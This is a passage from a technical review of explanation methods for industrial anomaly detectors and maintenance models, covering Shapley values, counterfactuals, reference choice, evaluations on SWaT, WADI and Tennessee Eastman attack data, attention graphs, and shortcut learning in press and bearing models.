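There are six orders in which to add the three signals:

| Order | L adds | V adds | F adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, V, F | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| L, F, V | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| V, L, F | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| V, F, L | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| F, L, V | 2 | 2 | 2 |
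| F, V, L | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 2.67 | 1.17 | 2.17 |

The averages add up to the full score of 6. F alone scores higher than L alone, because an outflow above its usual range is odd by itself, while a level that stays at 0.9 metres is only slightly odd. But L receives the larger share, because a level that does not rise conflicts with the open valve and the high outflow. L and V score 1 and 0 separately but 4 together, and the Shapley value splits the extra 3 points equally between them. L also gains from its conflict with F, while V and F are consistent with each other and gain nothing from being combined.

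V receives 1.17 although it is working and reporting its true state, because the calculation divides each conflict among the signals involved. It cannot determine which of them is false. An operator should therefore read the result as "the level does not fit the valve and the outflow", which is a good reason to check L but doesn't prove that L is wrong.

Three signals give eight sets, but 51 signals, the number in the SWaT water-treatment data, give more than two thousand trillion. SHAP therefore estimates the shares from a selection of sets by fitting a weighted linear model. Sets that contain very few or nearly all signals get the most weight, because they make the effect of a single signal easiest to isolate. With the eight signals of the Purdue reactor, a set of one signal gets 20 times the weight of a set of four. SHAP works with black-box access, but it needs normal data to stand in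 for the absent signals.

The number of players grows with the length of the time window. A window of 50 steps from 51 signals has 2,550 readings, and scoring each one would take a lot of computation and produce an explanation that is hard to use. *ShaTS* (2025), a Shapley method for industrial anomaly detection, identifies the important instants, components and processes instead of scoring each reading separately. For the Purdue reactor, Dahm and colleagues divided each signal's history into short stretches and treated each as a player. *TGTV* (2026), a method for drone telemetry, uses six time segments as players. With its published settings, it samples only four of the 720 possible orders and uses two background windows, so chance may considerably affect its scores.

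### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual attribution makes a single comparison for each signal, whereas Shapley values average over many. Fung and colleagues test two forms of it. The additive form starts from normal operation and replaces one signal with its observed values. The subtractive form starts from the observed data and returns one signal to normal. Both need only black-box access to the model and a reference, and they take about one model run per signal.

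For the tank, the additive scores are 1 for L, 0 for V and 2 for F, so F ranks first. The subtractive scores are 4 for L and 2 each for V and F, so L ranks first. The rankings differ because adding one signal to normal data misses every conflict between observed signals, while removing one signal from the observed data eliminates all the conflicts that involve it.

The subtractive form also directly gives a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the alarm threshold is 3. Resetting L to normal lowers the score from 6 to 2 and stops the alarm, whereas resetting V or F lowers it only to 4. The message could be "There would be no alarm if the level had risen as the open valve implies". This points the operator to L, not to F as the first detector's counterfactual did.

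When no single signal is enough to explain the alarm, software has to search through combinations of signals or sizes of change, which takes more runs of the model. Idé and Abe propose such a search, called likelihood compensation, for a model bought from a vendor who discloses neither its parameters nor its training data. The method looks for the correction to the inputs, within a limited range, that would make the observed output most probable.

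In the tank, the first detector predicts F from L, and F reads 11.5 when the alarm begins. That outflow would be normal at a level of 1.32 metres, so the correction to L is +0.42 metres. The real level at that moment is 1.32 metres, so the explanation gives the operator the information they need. But the method corrects only the inputs and assumes the output is correct. If the flow meter were reading 2 litres too high and L were correct, the method would compute the same correction and report the wrong level.

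### What counts as normal

Most of these methods compare the alarm with normal operation, but a plant has many normal states. The table shows how the first detector's gap of 2 litres a minute is divided under four references, all states that the tank passes through every few minutes. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give identical answers for this gap because it is a difference between two terms.

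| Reference | Share of L | Share of F |
|---|---|---|
| The level on the screen: 0.9 m, 9.5 litres a minute | 0 | 2.0 |
| The typical state: 1.0 m, 10 litres a minute | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The nearest normal state: about 1.1 m, 10.5 litres a minute | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The fullest normal state: 1.2 m, 10.95 litres a minute | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Every row is a faithful account of the same alarm from the same detector, yet an engineer who wanted to blame either instrument could find a reference that supported doing so. The choice of reference may matter more than the choice of method. Idé and Abe show that the Shapley value and integrated gradients averaged over many references agree up to the second-order terms of a series expansion, at least for smooth models.

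*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* recommends using the nearest normal example as the reference for explaining an anomaly, on the grounds that the smallest change from abnormal to normal gives the simplest explanation. Many machines have several normal modes, such as heating and cooling, so the method first clusters the normal data and takes candidate references from each cluster. The paper proves that two references very close together lead to nearly the same attributions. But it also describes an anomaly equally far from two modes, where one reference attributes the anomaly entirely to one signal and the other attributes it entirely to a different signal. The paper accepts both attributions as valid, so the choice between them has to be made by someone who knows which mode the machine should have been in.

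Dahm and colleagues needed a reference that changed with the plant's operating state. SHAP commonly replaces absent values with an overall average or random samples. The reactor is usually far from its average power, so using the average would have introduced a sudden jump that does not occur in normal operation. Their reference therefore holds the neutron count and control-rod positions at their values from the first second of the window, and sets the rates of change and rod movements to zero. SHAP then assigns attribution to the signals whose movement during the window changed the prediction error.

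This suited their attacks, in which an intruder replayed data from a shutdown, because the false signals changed over time. It would fail on the tank, where L reads 0.9 throughout any window that starts after the tampering. Holding L at its first value would then change nothing, so L, the only false signal, would score zero.

A reference can also differ from signal to signal. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, replace one sensor's readings with those from normal windows in which the other sensors looked similar. They find these windows using a compressed representation of the data and average the drop in the anomaly score over them. For the first tank detector, normal windows with an outflow near 11.5 have levels of about 1.2 metres. Replacing L with that level removes 1.5 litres of the gap, so L scores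 1.5 instead of the 0.5 it gets with the typical level. F still ranks first with 2.0, but the scores no longer add up to the gap.

Mishra and colleagues prove a limit on how far these conditional scores can differ from the usual ones. This limit depends on how strongly the detector responds to the sensor and how much the other sensors narrow down its normal readings. They call the difference a bias in the usual method, but this assumes the conditional scores are the right ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats the two as separate modelling choices that agree only when the inputs are independent. Conditional scores also pose a problem in a plant, because the fault may already have disturbed the other sensors, and there may be no normal window with similar readings.

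### Valves that are only open or shut

Detectors usually receive a valve's state as a number, such as 1 for open and 0 for shut, and treat it like a level or a flow, as do the attribution methods. Valve V is open about half the time in normal operation, so its average is about 0.5, a value it never takes.

If the data code a valve V as 0 when shut and 1 when open, integrated gradients from shut to open average the derivatives at values such as 0.1 and 0.2, where the network had no training examples. V's share therefore depends partly on how the network happened to interpolate between the two real states. LIME may also create a copy of the input in which V is 1.3, which is not a real state. Saliency maps multiply the derivative by the input, so a shut valve always scores zero, even when an attacker has shut it.

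Fung and colleagues think this is probably why attributions did worst on on/off actuators in their tests, and they suggest that detectors should model such signals as states. An engineer who cannot change the detector can still choose an explanation method that switches V only between open and shut. Shapley values and counterfactuals allow this because they don't need derivatives. The reference still has to fit the new state. If V is switched to open, a level taken from a window in which the tank was draining would create a conflict that never occurred in the plant.

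### Choosing a method

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and recommend reporting them with the scores. For an alarm, the record should include at least the output being explained, the input window and the normal reference. The table matches the methods to common situations.

| Model | Access | Purpose | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small readable model or balance rule | The rule itself | Show why the alarm sounded | Display the rule and the values that broke it | The rule covers only relations that someone wrote down |
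| Detector that predicts every signal | Expected and observed values | Get a first list of signals to check | Error ranking | A large error may be a consequence of the fault |
| Neural-network detector | Parameters | Find the inputs to which the error is most sensitive | Saliency map | Depends on scaling; unsuitable for on/off signals |
| Neural-network detector | Parameters and normal data | Divide the rise in error among continuous signals | Integrated gradients | Depends on the reference |
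| Any detector | Queries only | Debug the prediction of one signal | LEMNA, or LIME if the model is nearly linear there | Altered inputs may be physically impossible |
| Any detector with few signals, or with signals in groups | Queries and normal data | Divide the total error, including conflicts between signals | Shapley values or SHAP | Working signals share the blame for a conflict |
| Any detector | Queries and a normal reference | Find out whether one signal's return to normal would stop the alarm | Subtractive counterfactual | Stopping the alarm may not make the plant safe |
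| Vendor's model that predicts one value | Queries only | Estimate what the inputs should have been | Likelihood compensation | Assumes that the observed output is correct |
| Classifier of known faults | Parameters, or queries and normal data | Show what supported the chosen fault | Integrated gradients or SHAP on that fault's score | An unknown fault still receives a known label |

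## Whether an alarm explanation names the right component

Most of these methods produce a ranked list of signals. Researchers have to run them on attacks whose location they already know to find out how high the faulty component usually ranks. Before 2024, such tests were small, and Fung and colleagues found only two with quantitative results. One research team located eight out of ten attacks from the few signals with the largest prediction errors, and another tested two attacks. Fung and colleagues' own experiment covers 156 manipulations in three plants.

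### Three plants, five detectors, eight methods

SWaT, the six-stage water-treatment testbed, and WADI, a water-distribution testbed, are physical installations in Singapore. Staff at each recorded normal operation and then ran attacks, overriding sensor or actuator values for a fixed time and noting which ones they changed. Fung and colleagues used 32 attacks on SWaT and 15 on WADI. Some attacks changed several components at once, so the 47 attacks contain 67 manipulations of single components.

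The other 89 manipulations come from a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman chemical process. In each 40-hour run, the researchers shifted one sensor or actuator by two, three or five times the standard deviation of its normal signal and recorded how the simulated plant responded. They attempted 100 runs, but 11 triggered a shutdown that stopped the simulation.

The researchers used five types of detector. Three are neural networks that predict every signal from the previous 50 time steps. The CNN applies short filters along the time axis, while the GRU and the LSTM carry a memory from one step to the next. The other two detectors are simpler and handle each signal separately. AR predicts a signal from its last ten values, and PASAD measures how far a signal's recent course departs from its usual pattern.

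The researchers first compared the eight attribution methods (counterfactuals, LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, saliency maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and expected gradients) on an artificial test, and applied only the best three, SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps, to the attacks. For the test, they took a window of normal data and treated the network's own prediction as the true next state, which made the error zero. Then they shifted one signal by two standard deviations. All the error now came from that signal, so a good method should rank it first. For the CNN on SWaT, the three chosen methods ranked it between second and fourth on average, while ranking signals by their own error placed it about sixteenth.

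This test is easier than a real attack because the abnormal readings are certain to be in the window and no other component has had time to react. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on how integrated gradients or counterfactuals perform on real attacks.

### Measuring a ranking with AvgRank

To compare plants of different sizes, Fung and colleagues divide the manipulated component's position in the list by the number of signals. AvgRank is the average of this fraction over all cases. Suppose a plant has 50 signals, and a method ranks the manipulated component 1st, 5th and 24th in three attacks. The fractions are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.48, so AvgRank is 0.20. Lower is better, and a random order would score about 0.5.

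In the example, the component never ranked close to tenth, although an AvgRank of 0.20 suggests that it did. Two of the three lists would have helped an operator, and the third would have been nearly useless. An evaluation is therefore more informative if it also reports how often the component ranked first, in the top five or in the top ten.

### Results at the moment of the alarm

For each manipulation, the researchers ranked the signals by each signal's error at the first alarm. The table shows the results as percentages of the manipulations that each detector found.

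| Detector | Found, out of 156 | Right component first | In top five | In top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

Even with the CNN, the signal with the largest error was the wrong one in about six out of ten detected manipulations. The CNN missed 53 of the 156 manipulations, so it detected the manipulation and ranked the right component first in only about a quarter of all cases.

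AR and PASAD found the most manipulations but were worst at locating them. Fung and colleagues think this is because these detectors ignore the relations between signals. If a manipulated sensor makes a pump run longer than usual, a detector that models the pump on its own flags the pump, because it cannot identify the longer run as a normal response to the sensor's reading. Operators who choose a detector by the number of attacks it finds could therefore get poor explanations.

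The attribution methods did no better than error ranking at this point. With the CNN, SHAP had an AvgRank of 0.224, LEMNA 0.246 and saliency maps 0.257, all worse than the 0.187 for error ranking. They also did worse than error ranking with the GRU and the LSTM, although all three methods had done well in the artificial test.

### Too early and too late

Timing accounts for much of the difference. If a detector raises an alarm ten steps after a manipulation begins, at least 40 of the 50 steps in its input window are normal data. If the alarm comes several minutes later, the whole window is abnormal, but by then the controller has been reacting to the false value and other signals have also left their usual ranges. Of the CNN's 103 detections, 52 came within the first 50 steps, 41 came after at least 100, and the other ten fell in between.

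In the tank example, an explanation can fail because it comes too early or too late. Suppose a detector reads the last 50 seconds of the level L, the valve state V and the outflow F. Ten seconds after the attacker freezes the L reading at 0.9 metres, the true level has risen by less than two centimetres, so there is little evidence of the attack. When the outflow alarm sounds after four and a half minutes, F is above its normal range and appears to be the cause. At 50 seconds, however, L should have risen by about nine centimetres with V open, but the reading hasn't moved. F is still normal at 9.9 litres a minute, so the frozen level is the only anomaly in the window.

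Fung and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with a window that started exactly when the manipulation did. The table gives AvgRank at the alarm, then with the aligned window.

| Method | CNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ranking | 0.187 → 0.164 | 0.141 → 0.146 | 0.171 → 0.177 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 → 0.164 | 0.221 → 0.150 | 0.248 → 0.192 |
| SHAP | 0.224 → 0.167 | 0.193 → 0.139 | 0.214 → 0.171 |
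| LEMNA | 0.246 → 0.112 | 0.242 → 0.083 | 0.236 → 0.107 |

LEMNA improved most. In a plant with 51 signals, its improvement with the CNN would raise the manipulated component's rank from about 13th to about 6th.

A control room cannot align the window this way, because nobody there knows when the attack began. The researchers could do it only because the staff who carried out the attacks had recorded the times. An engineer working later from stored data can try several starting points. With the CNN, LEMNA's AvgRank was about as good for manipulations the detector had missed (0.106) as for those it had found (0.112), whereas error ranking's AvgRank was much worse for missed manipulations (0.334) than for found ones (0.164). The engineer may therefore be able to locate an attack from stored data even if it never caused an alarm, provided that there is another reason to look at the right period.

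Some methods ranked components less accurately for early alarms than for late ones. With the CNN, LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.388 for alarms in the first 50 steps, 0.122 for the next 50 and 0.096 after that, so its ranking did not get worse as the disturbance spread. SHAP's AvgRank fell from 0.279 to 0.113, then rose to 0.182, which fits the account that a window can be too early or too late. These groups contain different attacks, and the middle one has only ten, so the exact figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a plant should show an early alarm immediately and add the ranking once the window contains more of the attack.

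### The manipulations that are hardest to locate

On/off actuators remained hard for the attribution methods even with the aligned window. LEMNA with the CNN had an AvgRank of 0.085 for sensors and 0.034 for actuators with a continuous range, but 0.291 for on/off actuators. Error ranking did better on sensors (0.162) than on continuous actuators (0.306) or on/off actuators (0.330). In a plant with 51 signals, LEMNA would on average rank a tampered on/off valve about fifteenth, so a valve's absence from a top-ten list is not enough to rule it out.

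All the methods did worse on small manipulations than on large ones. LEMNA also did much worse when an attacker changed several components together. Its AvgRank with the CNN rose from 0.070 for single-component attacks to 0.252 for multi-component attacks.

In most of the public data, the attacker sets a signal to a constant false value. Fung and colleagues used the chemical simulator to compare this with stealthier manipulations that reach the same size. When the false value climbed gradually, the CNN took 1,232 seconds on average to detect it, compared with 200 for a constant value, and LEMNA's AvgRank rose from 0.117 to 0.551, which is no better than a random order. When the attacker added a fixed amount to the true reading, which preserved its natural noise, LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.423. The comparison covers only the five sensors for which all three networks detected every version. A sensor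 that slowly drifts out of calibration produces a similar gradual change, so the weakness probably affects ordinary faults as well as attacks.

### Combining several rankings

Since error ranking was better on sensors and the attribution methods were better on continuous actuators, Fung and colleagues combined them. They rescaled the scores from error ranking, saliency maps and LEMNA and added them up. For actuators, they first multiplied the saliency and LEMNA scores by a weight β:

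- sensor: error + saliency + LEMNA
- actuator: error + β × (saliency + LEMNA)

The combination did better than any of its parts and did not need the attack's start time. Its AvgRank was lowest with β at 2.5 and the calculation made between 25 and 50 seconds after detection, which was the best practical configuration in the experiment. In a survey, seven practitioners rated a list of roughly this accuracy as moderately useful if it showed 20 signals.

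The advantage may shrink in another plant. The researchers compared values of β on the same manipulations they used to judge the result, so the value 2.5 partly reflects those attacks. The saliency map also needs white-box access to the network.

The time taken to compute the ranking also matters. For the tank, the requirement sheet allows 20 seconds before the alarm appears with the fallback instruction to close V. A ranking that is ready after 25 seconds would miss that limit, but it could still help the field operator decide which instrument to check.

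### Adding the relations between components

The 2024 experiment tested methods that give each signal its own score. Researchers have since tried to locate attacks on SWaT with methods that represent the relations between components. Three such studies, from 2025 and 2026, report some success, but none covers all three plants or includes the combined ranking from 2024, so there is no direct evidence that the newer methods improve on that ranking.

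#### Factorisation machines

Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, replace the linear surrogate of LIME with a factorisation machine, a model originally developed for recommendation systems. The software still fits this model to altered copies of the input, but the formula now includes pairs of signals:

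*ŷ* = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ ⟨*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

Here *b* is a constant, *w*ᵢ is the weight of signal *i*, and the last sum runs over all pairs of signals. Each signal has a short list of numbers *v*ᵢ, and the dot product of two lists, ⟨*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩, is the weight of that pair. With 51 signals there are 1,275 pairs. Fitting a separate weight for each would take a lot of data, but with ten numbers per signal the model needs to fit only 510 numbers to get all the pair weights.

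For the tank, this could show the conflict between L and V as a weight on the pair, whereas the Shapley calculation split it between the two signals. An operator could read the pair weight as "the level and the valve do not fit together". But to compare their method with others, Avdalović and colleagues add up the pair weights to get one score per signal, so their accuracy figures do not measure this advantage.

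They computed the scores for an LSTM detector and averaged them over the 50 steps after each alarm. On the eight detected SWaT attacks that involved several components, AvgRank was 0.154, compared with 0.189 for SHAP and 0.201 for LEMNA. Over all detected SWaT attacks it was 0.341, worse than SHAP's 0.291. Every method ranked the right component first less than 7% of the time.

Eight attacks is a small sample, and it isn't clear that the pair weights produced the gain, since LIME, which has none, came second on the same attacks with 0.171. The study also omits error ranking, which in 2024 had beaten SHAP and LEMNA at the moment of the alarm.

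The results on WADI were very different. On attacks against single components, SHAP ranked the right component first 71% of the time, and the better of two versions of the factorisation machine did so 56% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the choice of attacks, but a method's accuracy in one plant may not carry over to another.

#### Energy-based graphs

The energy that Evangelatos and colleagues assign to each state *x* of the plant comes from a graph whose links follow the process layout and the control logic:

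*E*(*x*) = Σ φᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ φᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The terms φᵢ are high when a single signal has an unusual value. The terms φᵢⱼ are high when two linked signals are inconsistent, such as an open valve and an unchanging level. A continuous signal's score is the size of the derivative ∂*E*/∂*x*ᵢ. For a valve or pump, the score is the difference between the energy with the component on and with it off, which avoids the intermediate valve positions that cause problems for gradients. Each score depends only on a component and its neighbours in the graph, so the calculation stays manageable in a large plant if the graph has few links.

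A second score, the free energy, covers more than the present state. The software holds one component fixed, samples many possible states of the others, and combines their average energy with a measure of how uncertain they remain. The score helps identify components that influence the whole plant.

The near-perfect Precision@k results described earlier are hard to interpret because Evangelatos and colleagues show curves without stating how many attacks they cover. The measure also depends on what the labels count as a cause. If an attacker manipulated one component, only one of four listed components can be correct, so Precision@4 cannot exceed a quarter. Avdalović and colleagues classify 28 of SWaT's 41 attacks as single-component attacks. Evangelatos and colleagues say their labels record which components an attack "affected", which may include pumps that only responded to a false reading.

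In their results, the top-ranked component is right more often as they add variables, but a measure of the whole ranking gets worse. They explain each trend separately and do not reconcile the two. They report that the scores for the overflowing tank in their example matched the expected chain of cause and effect, but they do not publish the scores.

#### Attention graphs

Attention sets how much each input contributes to a neural network's calculation. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) use it to build a detector in which every sensor and actuator is a node in a graph. The network first summarises the last minute of each signal. It then forms a new description of each signal from a weighted mixture of the others, and uses this description to predict the signal. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the software keeps the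 six largest for each signal.

When an alarm sounds, the display marks the signals with the largest errors and draws the strongest attention weights as links to and from them. Error ranking therefore still determines the suspect, and the attention weights are meant to show how it relates to the rest of the plant.

The detector found 20 of the 41 attacks in SWaT's 2015 data. Koistinen and colleagues judged that it pointed to the right place in 15 of the 20 and that the links were causally right, at least in part, in 12. They based these judgements on published descriptions of the plant and acknowledge that they are not experts in its operation. They also accepted a component as the right place if the attack had immediately affected it, so an explanation that named the flow meter F would count as correct for the tank.

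One attack manipulated DPIT301, a sensor in the third stage, but the detector raised its alarm at a flow meter in the sixth. It flagged DPIT301 only after seven minutes, because the errors elsewhere were larger. The attention links connected the two stages, and earlier research had found that this attack disturbs pumps in the sixth. An operator could have reached the right sensor by following the links, but would have gone to the wrong stage by checking only the named component.

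The links also helped to check the detector. A version that used only summaries of network traffic found nine attacks, but its alarms pointed to the wrong controllers and its links made no sense, so Koistinen and colleagues concluded that it had found the attacks by chance. When they added data from inside the messages, the detector found 22 attacks, and they judged that it had located 15 of them correctly. These explanations could identify a controller, but not the sensor or valve behind it.

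### Why an attention weight may not follow a physical cause

Koistinen and colleagues report an objection from the developers of PCGAT, another attention-based detector: weights a network learns purely from data need not correspond to physical causes, so an operator who treats them as causes may be misled about where an anomaly began and how it spread.

The reason is that training rewards good predictions. Suppose a neighbouring tank has an inlet valve W that always opens and closes with V. The network can predict the level L equally well from either valve, so it may give W the larger weight. The display would then link W to L, although closing W would not stop the first tank from filling. The direction of a link can also mislead, because the outflow helps to predict the level even though the level drives the outflow.

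Koistinen and colleagues found that their graphs often had strong links between pumps and valves that behaved alike, even when these were far apart in the plant and had no causal connection. They then gave the network a prior graph, which connects the components within each stage and links neighbouring stages according to the plant's description. For an attack on a chemical sensor, the meaningless links disappeared. PCGAT goes further and builds its graphs from the physical process and the controllers, because connecting every sensor to every other one takes a lot of computation and makes the result hard to read.

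A strong prior graph can also suppress real connections between distant stages. The link that led back to DPIT301 ran from the third stage to the sixth, and a graph that allowed only links between neighbouring stages might have lost it. An engineer who draws such a graph should therefore include known long-distance effects, such as shared water, power or control signals, as well as the pipes between adjacent tanks.

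Physical links do not solve the problem of false alarms, which tests of localisation accuracy leave out. Fung and colleagues score only real manipulations, and Avdalović and colleagues removed false alarms before comparing methods. Koistinen and colleagues set their detector to allow about one false alarm every three hours. On normal data from 2017, two years after the training data, it raised three or four an hour and kept naming the same few sensors. They attributed this to drift in the plant's normal behaviour but did not investigate the signals. One of those sensors may have needed recalibration, in which case the explanation was useful even though there was no attack. If the sensors were sound, an operator would have received several lists an hour that named only working sensors.

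## Explaining predictions of wear and defects

Maintenance models are designed to detect the slow changes that cause false alarms in an anomaly detector. Some estimate remaining useful life, the time until a part can no longer do its job. Others classify a machine's present condition from its vibration, temperature or electrical current, and models that analyze camera images detect visible defects such as cracks. Engineers often have hours or weeks to examine these predictions, so they can check an explanation against what they know about how the part wears.

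### What an explanation looks like

Suppose a pump supplies the tank. Its vibration has reached 4 millimetres a second and rises by 0.1 a day, and the pump needs replacing when it reaches 7. A simple model predicts (7 − 4) / 0.1 = 30 days of remaining life. For a typical pump, with a vibration of 3 that rises by 0.05 a day, it would predict 80 days. The Shapley calculation attributes 15 days of the 50-day difference to the higher level and 35 to the faster rise. The engineer can then check when the rise began and whether the pump was running at a different speed that week.

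Learned models combine many more signals, but their explanations can take the same form. *Shedding Light on Explainable AI* (2026), a review of 163 studies on railways, bridges and other infrastructure, gives the example of a rail fastener that a model predicts will fail within days. The prediction has limited value unless the maintenance team knows whether vibration, temperature or past wear led to it. According to the review, researchers rarely test such explanations on noisy or incomplete data, which are common in practice.

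The most useful explanation of a prediction based on vibration is often a frequency. A rolling bearing has balls that run between two rings. If the outer ring has a crack, each passing ball strikes it, and engineers can calculate how often this happens from the bearing's speed and dimensions. In a typical bearing with eight balls, a ball strikes the crack about three times per turn, or about 75 times a second at 1,500 turns a minute.

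An explanation of an image model's prediction is usually a heat map over the image. Grad-CAM, a common method, takes a network's last grid of image features, weights each feature by its effect on the score for "defect", and adds them up to produce the map. In a photograph of a rail fastener, the bright area should cover the broken clip. If it covers a number painted beside the track, the network may have learned to associate that section of track with broken clips. In many networks one cell of the grid corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, so the map is too coarse to trace a fine crack.

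### Units that an engineer can read

A single time step rarely means anything to an engineer. Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, studied crimping, which joins a wire to a metal terminal by pressing them together. Their model classifies each joint from 500 force readings taken during the press stroke. When they applied SHAP to the individual readings, no single reading explained the result in their example. The nine most important readings scored only 0.01 to 0.02 each, while the other 491 together scored 0.66.

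Hofmann and colleagues grouped the force readings into four work phases, in which the tool centres the terminal, rolls its edges around the wire, compresses the joint, and springs back. For joints with one or two missing strands, the explanations' average score was highest in the rolling phase. For joints with three missing strands or with insulation caught in the crimp, it was highest during compression. The display colours the force curve by phase, so an operator can see where in the stroke to look. Hofmann and colleagues report that a retraining test and process experts' ratings supported the explanations.

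Even when readings are grouped by phase, which phase scores highest can depend on whether we average the scores or add them up. Over all the joints with missing strands, rolling has the higher average per reading, at 0.0020 compared with 0.0017 for compression. But compression has 195 readings and rolling has 75, so compression has the higher total, at about 0.33 compared with about 0.15.

Vibration needs a different unit because a fault repeats throughout the recording. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, found that attributions on raw bearing vibrations showed no recognisable pattern. They rewrote each recording as

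vibration = envelope × cos(phase)

where the envelope is the slowly changing strength of the vibration. Bearing specialists already look for the fault frequency in the envelope's spectrum. The method keeps the phase fixed, converts the spectrum back into a vibration signal, and runs the original model on it. It can therefore score each frequency without retraining the model.

Engineers can also split a signal into trend, cycle and remainder. An outdoor pump's temperature, for example, might combine a slow rise over months, a daily swing, and irregular jumps. If a prediction of the pump's remaining life depends mostly on the daily swing, the model may be responding to the weather.

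*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) shows that deep models for time series often rely on single points that happen to correlate with the label. Averaging scores over a larger unit, such as a whole phase, could hide such a point, so a developer should keep the raw scores even if the operator never sees them.

### A study that used explanations to improve a model

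In January 2026, Jutte and Odyurt used signal components to find out why a neural network made mistakes when identifying a computer's condition. Their study, *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured the electrical current of a small computer while it processed images. The computer ran normally, with a faulty cooling fan, or with a low and unstable supply voltage. The network had to identify the condition from windows of 100 readings of the current.

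They split the current into five components:

current = levels + peaks + scale × (low frequency + high frequency)

"Levels" is the average current between abrupt changes, and "peaks" are outliers. "Scale" is the size of the remaining fluctuations, and the last two components are the slow and fast parts of those fluctuations. Five components give 32 combinations, few enough to calculate the SHAP values exactly. To remove a component, the software replaced it with the same component from a comparable recording.

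Jutte and Odyurt applied this to six processing cycles kept out of training. The network relied most on levels, followed by fast fluctuations and peaks. When it misclassified a window, the contribution of levels to the correct class had usually dropped. Some component's contribution has to drop when the score for the correct class falls, so the useful finding is that it was levels. Most errors confused normal operation with the faulty fan, and many occurred where the two conditions had similar current levels.

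The researchers guessed that a longer window would help because it could include several levels. They retrained the network with longer windows and measured again:

| Window | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 readings | 83.78% |
| 200 readings | 87.9% |
| 400 readings | 92.3% |

The share of errors fell by more than half. The contribution of levels also grew and became steadier, as they had predicted.

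The evidence for the method is weaker than the improvement suggests. The researchers used the same six cycles to find the problem and to measure the gain, and those cycles came from the computer that had supplied the training data. They also did not compare their approach with automated tuning, which might have found the longer window without any explanation. With the longer window, the model needs four times as many readings before its first output.

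A later test raises doubts about the component scores themselves. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, reimplemented the component method and compared it with their own method on two sets of industrial sensor data. They measured how well the score for each part of the signal predicted the effect of removing that part. The ranking of the two methods depended on what replaced the removed part. With a realistic artificial signal, the component method scored about zero on both sets, and their own method scored 0.86 and 0.54. With a simpler replacement, the component method scored 0.23 and 0.05, and theirs scored 0.05 and −0.08. Each set had only 24 examples.

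### Shortcuts

A model can get a high test score by relying on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection with it. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's body language (*Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, 2019).

*Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a high-speed metal press. A sensor recorded the force during each stroke, and a neural network had to detect defective production. The researchers created the defects by changing the springs that hold the metal sheet down, which made parts tear. They ran the press at six speeds from 80 to 225 strokes a minute. Speed did not affect part quality, but it changed the friction and therefore the force curve.

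The training data were deliberately limited to normal strokes at the three lower speeds and defective strokes at the three higher speeds. The test data had the opposite pairing, so a model that used only speed would have got every test stroke wrong. The network's accuracy was 0.66, so it had probably learned something about the defect as well. When the training data included normal and defective strokes at the same speeds, accuracy was 0.95.

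Integrated gradients showed that the network concentrated on two parts of the stroke, the beginning and the end of deep drawing, in which the punch forms the part. An expert knew that friction in these parts varies with speed. Kraus and colleagues marked them as wrong reasons and retrained the network with an added penalty:

training loss = prediction loss + λ × average of (attribution × mask)²

The mask is 1 in the marked parts and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network could reduce the penalty only by relying less on the marked parts. Accuracy rose to 0.78, but new explanations showed that the network now used two other speed-dependent parts, where the plate that holds the sheet touches down and lifts off. With all four parts marked, accuracy reached 0.82.

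This correction requires expert time, though perhaps not much. In a separate fault-detection dataset with an artificial shortcut added by the researchers, accuracy was 0.74 without correction, 0.88 with 5% of the samples marked, and 0.93 with all of them marked. A mask can also remove useful evidence, because the four parts of the press stroke cover about a quarter of the curve and may contain some signs of a real defect. Recording both good and defective parts at every speed is the better remedy if an engineer can do it.

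Bearing models often learn a shortcut that an explanation is less likely to reveal. Each bearing has its own vibration pattern, so a model can memorise which bearings in the dataset are damaged. It can then score well if the test includes recordings from the same bearings. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler et al., 2025) examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight divided the recordings at random, and nine divided them by operating condition, such as load or speed. Both methods allow the same bearing to appear in training and testing. Nearly all the papers reported accuracy above 97%. In earlier studies that tested on unseen bearings, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60%.

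Vieira and colleagues simulated 48 bearings, with features for both damage and identity, to show how misleading it can be to test models on the bearings they were trained on. No model that used only the damage features could exceed 90.3% accuracy, but models tested on bearings from their training data did. These tests also made logistic regression look better than a small decision tree, although the tree did better on new bearings once training included at least four bearings.

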